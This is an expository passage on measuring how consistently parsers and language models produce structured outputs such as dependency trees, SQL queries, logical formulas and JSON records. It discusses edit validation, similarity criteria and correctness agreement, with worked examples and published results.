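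They acknowledge that some of these numbers were not years, but think the argument about consistency also holds for sums of money or temperatures, because one four-digit number replaces another and the sentence remains intelligible. This is convincing for English, because "The archive holds 1985 files" and "The archive holds 1762 files" have the same grammar, and no four-digit number takes the singular *file*.

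Russian grammar is less accommodating, because the number determines the form of the noun that it counts. Universal Dependencies' *nummod* guideline for Russian distinguishes three groups of numerals. The word for *one* agrees with its noun like an adjective. When the phrase is in the nominative, the case of the subject, *two*, *three* and *four* require the noun to be in the genitive singular, and numerals from *five* upwards require the genitive plural. The same happens in the accusative with inanimate nouns. In a longer number the last word decides, except that numbers ending in 11 to 14 behave like *five*. With *fayl*, the Russian word for a computer file, this gives:

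| Number ends in | Form of the noun | Example | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, but not 11 | Nominative singular | 1981 *fayl* | nummod |
| 2, 3 or 4, but not 12, 13 or 14 | Genitive singular | 1762 *fayla* | nummod:gov |
| Anything else | Genitive plural | 1985 *faylov* | nummod:gov |

Changing the number can therefore correctly change the relation label in the last column, as well as the verb form. In the guideline's examples, "three men played" has a plural verb, and "five men played" has a neuter singular one.

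An edit that replaces only the digits leaves the noun in its old form. Changing 1985 to 1981 produces something roughly like "one files" in English, and it is no longer clear which tree a parser should return. Such clashes would be common. Of the numbers in the range that Kalpakchi and Boye used, 64% take the genitive plural, 27% the genitive singular and 9% the nominative singular. About 18 of the 50 replacements would therefore produce an ungrammatical phrase if the original number was 1985, and about 45 if it was 1981.

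Ukrainian has the same difficulty. Website Spec, a reference for web developers, lists it with Russian and Polish among the languages in which the noun's form depends on the last digit of the number. Universal Dependencies' *numeric modifier governing the case of the noun* describes numerals in many Slavic languages that require their noun to be in the genitive.

Real years don't cause this problem, because Russian expresses a year as an ordinal, so "in 1984" is literally "in the 1984th year". Brigham Young University's guide *dates and times* explains that only the last number of the year takes the ordinal form. An ordinal behaves like an adjective, and the word for *year* stays the same whatever number comes before it. Accordingly, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 2010 and 1941 among the most frequent words tagged as adjectives in the Russian treebank it describes.

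The year edit is therefore unsound for many Russian counts, though it works for Russian years. A stricter test could require the word for *year* next to the number, or correct the noun after each replacement. Counts included by mistake would make a parser look less consistent than it is. They probably had little effect in this study, since the Russian parser's errors were the most consistent of the four.

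### Checking the edits

Faulty edits were the main cause of the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found in their metamorphic tests, so a study needs some way of confirming that its edits are irrelevant. Srikanth and colleagues set three conditions for what they call a label-preserving paraphrase:

1. The correct label stays the same.
2. The new text does not contradict the context.
3. The new text still fits the situation that the original describes.

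One task is to decide whether an extra piece of information makes a statement more or less convincing. The statement might be that it is okay to cancel a job interview, and the extra information that you are too lazy to get out of bed. An acceptable paraphrase of the extra information is that you lack the motivation to leave your bed, but not that you feel sick and can't get up, because sickness, unlike laziness, is a good reason to cancel.

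These conditions are looser than strict sameness of meaning, which works because the task has only two labels and many different wordings share each one. For a parser, the "label" is the whole gold structure, so the first condition is much stricter. A reworded question that drops one requested column fails it. With dependency trees, though, the third condition is unnecessary. "She left Paris in 1762" describes a different situation from the original but is still a good test.

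Srikanth and colleagues had people write 7,782 paraphrases and validated all of them by hand. This method is the most dependable but takes the most work.

*On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets a strict standard for adversarial examples, which are inputs edited to make a program fail. Human readers must judge that the edited sentence has exactly the same meaning as the original, because if the meaning changes even slightly, a semantic parser can correctly return a different logical form.

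Three crowd workers compared each edited sentence with its original, and the researchers kept the edited sentence if at least two workers judged that its meaning was unchanged. This left 83% of the sentences with replaced content words, 82% of those machine-translated into another language and back, and 61% of those with a new word order.

Huang and colleagues did not send edits of function words to crowd workers, because they judged that such edits rarely change the meaning. That is doubtful for one of their three data sets, which consists of requests about flights. Their method replaces function words with other, randomly chosen ones, and in "flights from Boston to Denver" the words *from* and *to* determine the direction of travel.

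Another approach starts from the gold (correct) SQL query instead of the original question. Safarzadeh and colleagues gave a language model this query and the schema, and asked it for ten questions that the query would answer. Since every question comes directly from the query, errors don't build up through repeated rewording. But the questions tend to borrow table and column names, which real users may not know, so a parser could look more consistent on them than it would in use.

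The method can also lose details. One original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The paraphrase asks for "the distribution of countries across different continents". Safarzadeh and colleagues present this as the same request in simpler grammar, but it doesn't mention the id, so if a parser leaves out that column, the edit is responsible for the difference.

### Similarity scores as a substitute for people

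Because human checking is slow, researchers often use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Safarzadeh and colleagues concluded from expert annotation that paraphrases scoring above 0.6 preserved the meaning, and more than 98% of their paraphrases exceeded that threshold.

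A single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely changing its embedding. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models compared rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally.

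The pattern held over a large set of sentences. Even when people had rated the paraphrase as nearly equivalent to the original, the negated sentence scored closer to the original in almost a quarter of cases. Cao found that negated pairs scored between 0.6 and 1 on all the general-purpose models tested. Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but a threshold of 0.6 would have accepted these negations. Adding *not* can affect the score even less in a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting it into a sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.98, while a harmless change gave 0.96.

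Embedding models are also weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, say 20% and 5%. The model should place the right answer closer to the question. On average, the models did so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and with four-digit integers they did no better than guessing. In an SQL test, a similarity score may therefore fail to reveal that a paraphrase has changed 2015 to 2009.

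*Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) deals with this by combining embedding similarity with a separate check that the numbers are unchanged. A tester of SQL parsers could extend that check to names, negations and comparison words such as *after* and *at least*. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that people would still be needed. They used similarity scores to pick the best candidates, but crowd workers then failed to confirm between 17% and 39% of them.

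Telling a language model what to preserve doesn't guarantee a sound edit either. Kostić and colleagues told theirs to keep technical terms when replacing words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points after synonym edits and 1.64 points after changes to sentence structure. Part of the larger drop may come from questions that the edits made harder or wrong.

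For dependency trees, the check has to concern grammar rather than similarity of meaning, because a passive sentence can score close in meaning to its active version and still need a different tree. The check also should not rely on the parser under test. Kostić and colleagues used a dependency parser to decide which sentences they could turn into the passive, which is reasonable when the systems being tested answer questions. If that same parser were being tested, its own mistakes would help determine which edits it was tested on.

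## When do two outputs contain the same kind of error?

Kalpakchi and Boye treat two trees as having the same kind of error if the trees differ only in the four-digit number that the test replaced. All relation labels, part-of-speech tags and morphological features must match. Such trees form an error cluster. If a parser attaches 1984 to *Paris* as *nmod* in one tree and does the same with 1762 in another, and the trees match everywhere else, they belong to one cluster. If the parser also gives *left* a different tag in one of the trees, they belong to different clusters, even though the mistake about the year is the same in both.

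This definition of an error can leave out the gold tree because all versions in a batch have the same gold tree apart from the number. If you list every place where an output departs from the gold tree, and what the parser put there instead, identical outputs will produce identical lists. Different outputs will produce different lists, because the output can be reconstructed from the gold tree and the list. So within a batch, two outputs contain the same errors exactly when they are the same output, which can be checked without annotated data. The gold tree is only needed to find out whether the shared output is wrong.

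The published cluster counts need careful interpretation because the procedure groups all the trees in a batch, including correct ones. The English training data had four batches in which the parser got the original right but at least one version wrong. Each of these batches had exactly two clusters and at least five correct trees. The correct trees must form one of the two clusters, so the wrong trees in each batch were all identical.

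The size of a cluster can also be misleading. In the batch that split into ten clusters, the smallest contains two trees, but both come from the number 1505, which the random draw produced twice. That cluster shows only that the parser returned the same tree for the same sentence.

### Error types across sentences

We can't use error clusters to compare errors in different sentences. Suppose the parser attaches the year to *Paris* in "She left Paris in 1984" and to *office* in "The firm sold its Oslo office in 1990". A linguist would call this the same mistake, because both times the parser attached the year to the object instead of the verb. But the two trees have different numbers of words, so swapping words can't turn one into the other.

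An error typology fills this gap by sorting errors into linguistic types. Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, built one for constituency parsers, which group words into nested, labelled phrases instead of linking pairs of words. In one of their examples, "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", the parser attached "in 1986" to the company, Applied, instead of to the naming. A phrase-by-phrase comparison with the gold tree finds seven errors, four extra phrases and three missing ones, although the parser made only one wrong decision. In a dependency tree, the same decision would produce a single wrong link.

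Their program repairs the parser's tree by moving, creating and deleting phrases until it matches the gold tree. It finds typical patterns of extra and missing phrases using templates that the researchers wrote by hand. In the example, moving "in 1986" higher in the tree corrects all seven errors at once. The program then classifies each repair by what it moved and what was nearby, so it counts this one as a prepositional phrase attachment error.

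The table shows some of the results for one parser on 2,416 sentences of newspaper text.

| Type of error | Errors | Wrong phrases | Wrong phrases per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase attachment | 846 | 1,455 | 1.7 |
| Clause attachment | 385 | 913 | 2.4 |
| Unclassified | 655 | 734 | 1.1 |
| Coordination (*and*, *or*) | 209 | 557 | 2.7 |
| Single-word phrase | 490 | 490 | 1.0 |

Coordination errors are less than half as frequent as single-word errors, but they account for more wrong phrases. Which type is the bigger problem therefore depends on whether one counts the parser's wrong decisions or the wrong phrases that result from them.

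Unlike error clusters, the typology requires a gold tree for every sentence. It also depends on the templates, which left about one error in seven unclassified. Finding the shortest series of repairs took too long, so the program works greedily from the bottom of the tree up, and a different order could sometimes change the classification.

Error types can also be too broad for someone who has to work around the errors. In "She left the house near Paris in 1984", a parser might attach the year to *house* in one version of the sentence and to *Paris* in another. Both are attachment errors, but a rule that repairs one will not repair the other.

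Similar typologies exist for logical formulas. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, examined 771 formulas that were well formed but not equivalent to the gold formula. They had the language model GPT-4o choose the most critical problem in each formula from a list of 11 types. The wrong number of quantifiers (expressions such as "there exists an *x*") accounted for 48.9% of the formulas, and this type and wrong predicate names together accounted for 81.8%. In one formula, for instance, the parser had merged playing and waiting into a single event. Since each formula received only one label, two formulas with the same label may still differ in their other errors.

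### The tree kernel

Kalpakchi and Boye find their clusters in four steps:

1. Convert each dependency tree into a grammatical-relation-centred tree, which has separate nodes for relation labels, tags and words.
2. Replace every word with its morphological features.
3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of trees in the batch with a tree kernel.
4. Link the pairs with a similarity of exactly 1 and search for groups in which every tree is linked to every other.

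After the second step, the correct tree for "She left Paris in 1984" looks like this:

```
root
├── VERB ── Tense=Past
├── nsubj ── PRON ── Case=Nom, Number=Sing
├── obj ── PROPN ── Number=Sing
└── obl
    ├── NUM ── NumForm=Digit, NumType=Card
    └── case ── ADP ── none
```

The tree for 1762 is now identical if the parser analysed both sentences the same way. The other words are also gone, which does no harm because they are the same throughout the batch.

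A tree kernel measures similarity by counting the fragments that two trees share. In the partial tree kernel that Kalpakchi and Boye use, a fragment is a node with any selection of the branches below it, as long as the pieces stay connected. Here is the count for the correct tree, `root(nsubj, obj, obl(case))`, and for the wrong one, `root(nsubj, obj(nmod(case)))`, in which the year hangs from *Paris*. It uses only the relation labels to keep the numbers small.

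| Top node of the fragment | Correct tree | Wrong tree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| nsubj | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| obj | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| obl or nmod | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **15** | **7** |

The 12 fragments in the first row come from three independent choices. A fragment that starts at *root* can include or omit *nsubj*, and include or omit *obj*. It can also omit *obl*, include it without *case*, or include it with *case*. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.

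Large trees have more fragments to share than small ones, so the raw count *K*(*a*, *b*) is hard to interpret. The normalised kernel always lies between 0 and 1:

*K*(*a*, *b*) / √(*K*(*a*, *a*) × *K*(*b*, *b*))

For the two trees above, this is 7 / √(17 × 15), or about 0.44.

Kalpakchi and Boye chose the kernel because an error near the root is more likely to make a tree useless to the program that reads it. Attachment scores don't reflect this; for example, the labelled attachment score is 80% whether the parser gets only the label *case* wrong or only *obl*. But *case* occurs in 6 of the 17 fragments and *obl* in 10, so the normalised kernel drops to 0.65 when *case* is wrong and to 0.41 when *obl* is wrong. A node higher up usually belongs to more fragments, because a fragment can only contain separate branches if it also contains the node that joins them.

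Tags and features magnify the effect. If every fragment has the same weight, the full version of the correct tree contains 660 fragments, the full version of the wrong tree contains 552, and the two share 72. The similarity falls from 0.44 to 0.12, although the parser still made only one wrong attachment. Kalpakchi and Boye found that, with the pretrained parsers, the average similarity between clusters ranged from 0 to 0.12, depending on the language and data set. They attribute the low values to many errors or to errors near the root, but the example shows that a single misplaced phrase can produce a value in this range.

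### Do the clusters require a clique search?

In graph theory, a clique is a group in which every member is linked to every other, and it is maximal if no other member can be added. Kalpakchi and Boye search for maximal cliques with the standard Bron–Kerbosch algorithm. For a batch of 50 trees, they must first compare 1,225 pairs.

The search is unnecessary here because two converted trees with a similarity of 1 are identical. The normalised kernel is 1 only if the trees contain the same fragments in the same proportions. Each tree is its own largest fragment, so each must also be a fragment of the other, which is possible only if they are the same.

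Identity is transitive, meaning that if *a* is identical to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is identical to *c*. The links therefore always form separate, complete groups. To find them, one can write each tree as a line of text without the swapped number, and put identical lines together. Leaving out the features for brevity, the correct tree becomes:

`1 PRON 2 nsubj | 2 VERB 0 root | 3 PROPN 2 obj | 4 ADP 5 case | 5 NUM 2 obl`

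Each entry gives the word's position, tag, head and relation. This method needs 50 lines instead of 1,225 comparisons, and it avoids rounding errors in the test for exactly 1. It's also slightly safer than comparing the converted trees, which contain no word positions. If the conversion lists a word's tag before its dependents, two adjacent names with the same features can produce the same converted tree whichever is the head.

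A clique search would make a difference with a lower threshold, say 0.9. Tree *a* could then be similar enough to *b*, and *b* to *c*, without *a* being similar enough to *c*. Tree *b* would belong to two clusters, so it would no longer be clear how many kinds of error the batch contains.

### Comparing only part of the tree

An error cluster requires a complete match, but one can also compare only the heads (an unlabelled match) or the heads and relation labels (a labelled match). Suppose a parser wrongly attaches the year to *Paris* in two versions of a sentence, first as *nmod* and then as *flat*, the relation for parts of a name. This is an unlabelled match but not a labelled one. For a program that only uses which words are attached to each other, the two errors are the same. The repaired quiz rule, which looks for an *nmod*, would handle the first version but not the second.

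*Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Magerman, 1994) shows how much the choice of matching criterion can matter when a parser's output is compared with gold trees. One version of Magerman's constituency parser matched the gold tree in every phrase, label and tag for 37.7% of 1,473 test sentences. The figure was 45.2% when tags were ignored. On sentences of up to 25 words, 78% of the trees passed a much weaker test, which requires only that no phrase in the output partly overlaps a phrase in the gold tree.

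Magerman defends the strict criterion of exact match, although annotators often fail to meet it. When they analysed the same sentence twice, the two trees were identical only about half the time in one treebank and 23% of the time in another. For test data, Magerman's solution was to have several people annotate each sentence and choose the consensus, which raised agreement above 90%. This problem doesn't arise when comparing a parser's outputs with each other, because no annotators are involved. Magerman's other concern does apply here, because an exact match criterion counts a trivial difference in structure the same as a complete misreading of the sentence.

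### Tree edit distance

A graded measure avoids this all-or-nothing verdict. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of steps that turn one tree into another, where each step inserts, deletes or renames a node. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-BiEval*, use it to evaluate structured data such as JSON records, and normalise it by the number of nodes in the larger tree:

1 − distance / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

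For the two small trees above, the edit distance is 3, since one can turn one tree into the other by deleting *obj*, renaming *obl* to *nmod* and inserting a new *obj* above it. Each tree has five nodes, so the normalised score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A single wrong label gives a distance of 1 and a score of 0.8 wherever it occurs, whereas the kernel depends on how close the label is to the root.

Two outputs can be equally far from the gold tree and still contain different kinds of error. For example, a tree with a wrong label on *She* and a tree with a wrong label on *Paris* are both one step from the gold tree. Comparing their errors therefore requires measuring the distance between the two outputs, and only a distance of zero gives the same guarantee as an error cluster.

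The order of the branches also complicates the comparison. Drchal (2026) explains in *Object Aligner* that fast algorithms exist for ordered trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for unordered ones, so no fast general solution is known. Zhao and colleagues treat their trees as ordered. Unless the fields are sorted first, two JSON records with the same fields in a different order can therefore receive a lower score, even though field order has no meaning in JSON.

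Zhao and colleagues score content separately from structure, because a record can contain all the right values in the wrong places. Their example is a user's address that appears at the top level of the record. To compute the content score, they break each record into triples of path, field name and value, then divide the number of triples that both records contain by the number that appear in either. The misplaced address counts as an error in this score too, because its path has changed.

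### Canonical forms and query results

Another method is to remove irrelevant differences before comparing two outputs. A normalisation *c* converts each output to a canonical form, and outputs *a* and *b* count as the same if *c*(*a*) = *c*(*b*). This criterion is transitive for any choice of *c*, so it always divides a batch into separate groups. The line of text without the swapped number is a canonical form for dependency trees.

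In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) standardise SQL queries. Their program turns each query into a syntax tree, renames table abbreviations in order of appearance and sorts conditions joined by AND. It then converts the tree back to text, removes simple column aliases and any final semicolon, and makes spacing and capitalisation consistent. After these steps, `year > 2015 AND city = 'Paris'` and `city = 'Paris' AND year > 2015` are identical.

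Even such modest rules can remove differences that matter. Lowercasing the whole query also turns *'Paris'* into *'paris'*. SQLite, the database system in the study, treats these as different values by default, so two queries with the same canonical form can return different rows.

The rules also leave many harmless differences in place. To count the singers from each country, one query might use `COUNT(*)`, which counts all rows, and another `COUNT(Singer_ID)`, which counts rows where the identifier isn't missing. If every singer has an identifier, the queries return identical results and a criterion based on results would treat them as the same, but their canonical forms differ.

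How much the verdict can depend on the criterion is clear from another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, in which the question is which car model has the lowest horsepower. Reduced to one table, the two queries are:

```
SELECT model FROM cars ORDER BY horsepower LIMIT 1

SELECT model FROM cars
WHERE horsepower = (SELECT MIN(horsepower) FROM cars)
```

The first query sorts the cars and takes the one at the top. The second finds the lowest value and returns every car that has it.

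| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Different | The wording differs. |
| Same canonical form | Different | One query sorts, the other contains a subquery. |
| Same result, one car has the lowest value | Same | Both return that car's model. |
| Same result, two models tie | Different | Sorting returns one model, the subquery both. |
| Same result, one car has no value | Different | SQLite sorts missing values first, while `MIN` skips them. |
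| Same result on every possible database | Different | Ties and missing values are possible. |

The original versions of these queries returned the same result on the benchmark's own database. Testing them on several databases, including some with ties and missing values, would have shown that they differ.

Identical results are weak evidence that two wrong queries contain the same error. A query that filters on the wrong column and one that misspells a city may both return an empty table. The user sees the same wrong answer, but a developer has to correct two separate faults.

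### Logical equivalence

A theorem prover can check whether two logical formulas are equivalent in every possible situation, not just on one database. Funakura and colleagues trained models to translate English sentences into first-order logic. They used the prover Vampire to test whether the output and the gold formula each follow from the other. If they do, the formulas are equivalent.

Unlike an exact match, this test ignores the order of conditions and the names of variables. For example, it treats "there is an *x*₁ that is a cat and runs" as equivalent to "there is an *x*₇ that runs and is a cat". It also detects less obvious equivalences involving negation or nested quantifiers.

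Funakura and colleagues compared the prover's verdicts with a graph-matching score, which measures how many components two formulas share. If the gold formula describes a jump and the output describes a high jump, the score is 0.5. The output is too specific but still implies the gold formula. The score is also 0.5 if the gold formula contains someone who eats and the output contains something eaten, though neither implies the other. A statement and its direct negation score 0, as do two unrelated statements. Testing for implication in each direction can show what kind of error separates two formulas, which the graph-matching score can't.

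One model, T5-Base, was trained on two versions of the gold formulas. The raw version came straight from an automatic tool. In the normalised version, all quantifiers were moved to the front, the variables were renumbered and the predicate names were simplified, which brought the formulas much closer to a canonical form.

| Gold formulas | Exact match | Logically equivalent | Graph-matching score |
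|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32.2% | 63.4% | 0.873 |
| Normalised | 67.4% | 68.9% | 0.880 |

An exact match misses almost half of the equivalent outputs when the formulas are raw, but very few when they are normalised, so with normalised formulas this simpler check would have worked nearly as well as the prover. For this to work, the model had to learn the conventions. GPT-5, since superseded, saw only five examples and produced equivalent formulas for 51.4% of the sentences but exact matches for 31.8%. Normalising its outputs as well would presumably have narrowed this gap.

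No procedure can decide equivalence for all first-order formulas, so a prover may run out of time, and its failure to find a proof doesn't show that two formulas differ. Equivalence can also group unrelated errors together, much as empty tables do, because all self-contradictory formulas are logically equivalent, whatever mistake made them contradictory.

### STED for JSON records

JSON records often contain free text, which neither exact matching nor a prover is suited to compare. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Semantic Tree Edit Distance (STED) for such records. STED treats field names like `user_name` and `userName` as equivalent, compares text values with embeddings and requires numbers to match exactly.

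Its central step is to decide which fields of one record correspond to which fields of the other. For every possible pair, the program calculates the cost of turning one field into the other, and the Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. Suppose the costs for two fields in each record are:

| | Field C | Field D |
|---|---|---|
| **Field A** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Field B** | 0.2 | 0.9 |

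A program that simply took the cheapest pair first would match A with C, leaving B with D at a total cost of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with D and B with C, for a total of 0.4. STED repeats this at each level of the record and calculates the similarity as

1 − min(1, (*d* + 0.1 × *u*) / *n*)

where *d* is the total cost of the matched pairs, *u* the difference in the number of fields and *n* the number of fields in the larger record. In the example, the similarity is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

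Because of the factor of 0.1, omissions lower the similarity very little. If one record has ten fields and the other lacks one of them but is otherwise identical, the similarity is still 0.99. A wrong value in the same field can lower it by up to ten times as much. In a medical record, a missing allergy would hardly affect the score.

To validate STED, Wang and colleagues made controlled changes to 75 JSON records and used four measures to compare the changed versions with the originals. BERTScore compares texts using embeddings, DeepDiff is a rule-based tool for comparing data, and the plain tree edit distance in this test doesn't compare values.

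| Change | STED | Plain edit distance | BERTScore | DeepDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields given equivalent names | 0.856 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Values paraphrased | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.805 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.799 |
| Nested fields flattened | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.897 | 0.809 |
| Flat fields grouped into nested ones | 0.000 | 0.506 | 0.989 | 0.781 |

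STED is the only measure that scores close to zero for both kinds of restructuring, either of which would break a program that looks for each value in a fixed place. It handles content less convincingly. Values with a changed meaning score 0.954 on average, only slightly below harmless paraphrases and well above harmless new field names, so no single threshold could accept the new names and reject most changes in meaning.

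Wang and colleagues also had six language models generate each record ten times at nine temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Because the input never changed, this experiment measured repeatability, not consistency under edits. All six models are now much less capable than the best current models.

| Model | Overall score, temperature 0.1 → 0.9 | Structure | Content |
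|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.717 → 0.581 | 1.000 → 0.988 | 0.565 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 0.595 → 0.570 | 0.875 → 0.950 | 0.464 → 0.416 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.674 → 0.428 | 0.860 → 0.704 | 0.583 → 0.319 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.527 → 0.361 | 0.755 → 0.722 | 0.456 → 0.264 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 → 0.334 | 0.825 → 0.838 | 0.387 → 0.215 |
| Nova Pro | 0.438 → 0.401 | 0.722 → 0.673 | 0.342 → 0.300 |

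All six models were less repeatable overall at the highest temperature than at the lowest, and most of the decline was in content. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept almost the same structure throughout.

The scores themselves are hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues give two definitions of consistency. One is the average similarity of all pairs of outputs. The other, which their results appear to use, depends only on how much the similarities vary:

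(1 / (1 + 2*σ*))²⁰

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the similarities, divided by its largest possible value. If every pair of outputs had a similarity of only 0.3, *σ* would be 0 and the score would be a perfect 1. The exponent also makes the score extremely sensitive to *σ*, so it falls to 0.67 when *σ* is 0.01 and to 0.15 when *σ* is 0.05. The scores can rank models whose outputs are broadly alike, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% of the content stayed the same.

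### Choosing a criterion

The right criterion ignores exactly the differences that the user of the output ignores. If the user is a program *h*, outputs *a* and *b* count as the same when *h*(*a*) = *h*(*b*). A changed tag on a word that the quiz rule never reads shouldn't split a cluster for that rule, but the word's features may be essential to a program that extracts rules of grammatical agreement.

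Someone who only reads the answer to a database question needs identical results, while an engineer who reviews and maintains the queries may also care about their structure. STED tolerates `userName` in place of `user_name`, which suits a human reader, but a program that looks up the exact name `user_name` would find nothing.

Drchal's Object Aligner lets the designer of a JSON record make such choices for each field. For example, the order of a meeting's agenda matters, but the order of a list of employees may not. STED ignores order in both. Object Aligner can also treat two organisation charts as the same when every employee has a new identification number, as long as the mentor-mentee links still connect the same people. STED would give a lower score because the numbers differ.

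The choice of criterion also affects the minimum error rates described earlier, which are valid only if the criterion treats any two correct outputs as the same. Canonical SQL does not meet this condition, because language models often reach the correct result with differently structured queries, as Zhou and colleagues found. A criterion that is too loose keeps the minimum valid but may make it far too low, because it treats some wrong outputs as the same as correct ones.

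## How can consistency be measured separately from correctness?

Output agreement is the probability that two outputs in a batch are the same structure, and correctness agreement is the probability that they are both right or both wrong. For a question with only two possible answers, the two measures are equal because two wrong answers must be identical. A parser can be wrong in many ways, so its correctness agreement can be perfect while its outputs hardly ever match.

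### Correctness agreement

Srikanth and colleagues defined correctness agreement, which they call paraphrastic consistency or P_C, for reasoning problems with two possible answers. They wanted to know how likely a model's answer would be to stay right, or stay wrong, if the author had worded the question differently. An ordinary test set can't show this, because it contains only one wording of each question.

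Let *θ* be the share of versions in a batch that a system gets right. If we draw two versions at random, the probability that both are right is *θ*², and the probability that both are wrong is (1 − *θ*)². Averaging over all batches, written E, gives the correctness agreement *C*:

*C* = E[*θ*² + (1 − *θ*)²] = 1 − 2 E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)]

The term *θ*(1 − *θ*) is also the variance of correctness within a batch, if a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Over the whole test set, where the accuracy is *A*, the variance is *A*(1 − *A*). The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

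*A*(1 − *A*) = E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] + Var(*θ*)

The E term is the variation that comes from wording. Var(*θ*) is the variation between batches, which exists because some problems are harder than others. Dividing the E term by the total gives the share of the variance due to wording:

share due to wording = (1 − *C*) / (2*A*(1 − *A*))

Accuracy therefore limits how low *C* can go. The minimum is 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*), which occurs when every batch has the same accuracy as the whole test set. For an accuracy of 80%, *C* can range from 0.68 to 1. The table shows three invented systems, each tested on ten batches of five versions.

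| Right answers per batch | Accuracy | Correctness agreement | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in eight batches, 0 in two | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 in six batches, 4 in two, 2 in one, 0 in one | 80% | 0.89 | 35% |
| 4 in all ten batches | 80% | 0.68 | 100% |

A developer would treat these systems differently. The system in the top row fails on two problems however they are worded, so it probably lacks the knowledge or skill to solve them. The system in the bottom row can solve every problem but fails on one wording in five.

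The formula overstates consistency in small batches because it includes draws that pick the same version twice, and a version always agrees with itself. In a batch with one right and one wrong version, the formula gives 0.5, although the only distinct pair disagrees. Counting only distinct pairs avoids this. When four of five versions are right, six of the ten distinct pairs agree, which gives 0.60 instead of 0.68. The difference is small in batches of 50.

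### Results on paraphrased reasoning problems

Srikanth and colleagues measured correctness agreement on ParaNLU, their collection of human paraphrases of 1,000 problems. Three quarters of the problems use the task described earlier, judging whether new information makes a statement more or less convincing. In the rest, a model chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events.

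The problems in ParaNLU were deliberately chosen to vary in difficulty, and they include many on which a trained model had little confidence in the right answer. Reweighting the problems gives an estimate of the results on an ordinary test set. On the part of ParaNLU that comes from SNLI, a data set based on image captions, this raised the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa from 53.8% to 84.6% and its correctness agreement from 74.8% to 90.1%. Correctness agreement, like accuracy, therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model.

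The table gives the reweighted results for the SNLI part. The minimum and the share due to wording follow from the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | Minimum agreement | Correctness agreement | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 50.1% | 80.9% | 38% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 52.2% | 74.2% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 68.6% | 84.1% | 51% |
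| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 24% |

These models are all several years old, but comparing them shows how to interpret the measure. RoBERTa's agreement is nine points higher than that of the bag-of-words model, which ignores most of the word order. Yet wording accounts for the same share of the variance in both, so RoBERTa's higher agreement comes from its higher accuracy.

GPT-3 Curie has high agreement but hardly does better than guessing, probably because it leans towards one of the two answers whatever the problem. On the choice between explanations, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM, a small neural network, both reached 100% agreement with about 52% accuracy, as one would expect if they always picked the same option. The share of variation in correctness due to wording doesn't identify such a model either, because it is zero when the model always gives the same answer.

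Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. With 5% or less, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so its accuracy was around 50% and the agreement between its answers to different wordings of a problem was very high. With more examples, its accuracy rose and its agreement fell, because it had begun to distinguish between problems and sometimes gave different answers to two wordings of the same one.

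Both measures improved with more pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text. Agreement rose fastest between 1 million and 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Between 100 million and about 30 billion tokens, agreement improved only about as much as expected from the gain in accuracy, and the share due to wording hardly changed.

Measured consistency also depends on who writes the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 machine-written paraphrases and checked them by hand. RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human ones in three of the four parts of the data. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, so a test that relies on machine paraphrases may make a system look more consistent than it will be for its users.

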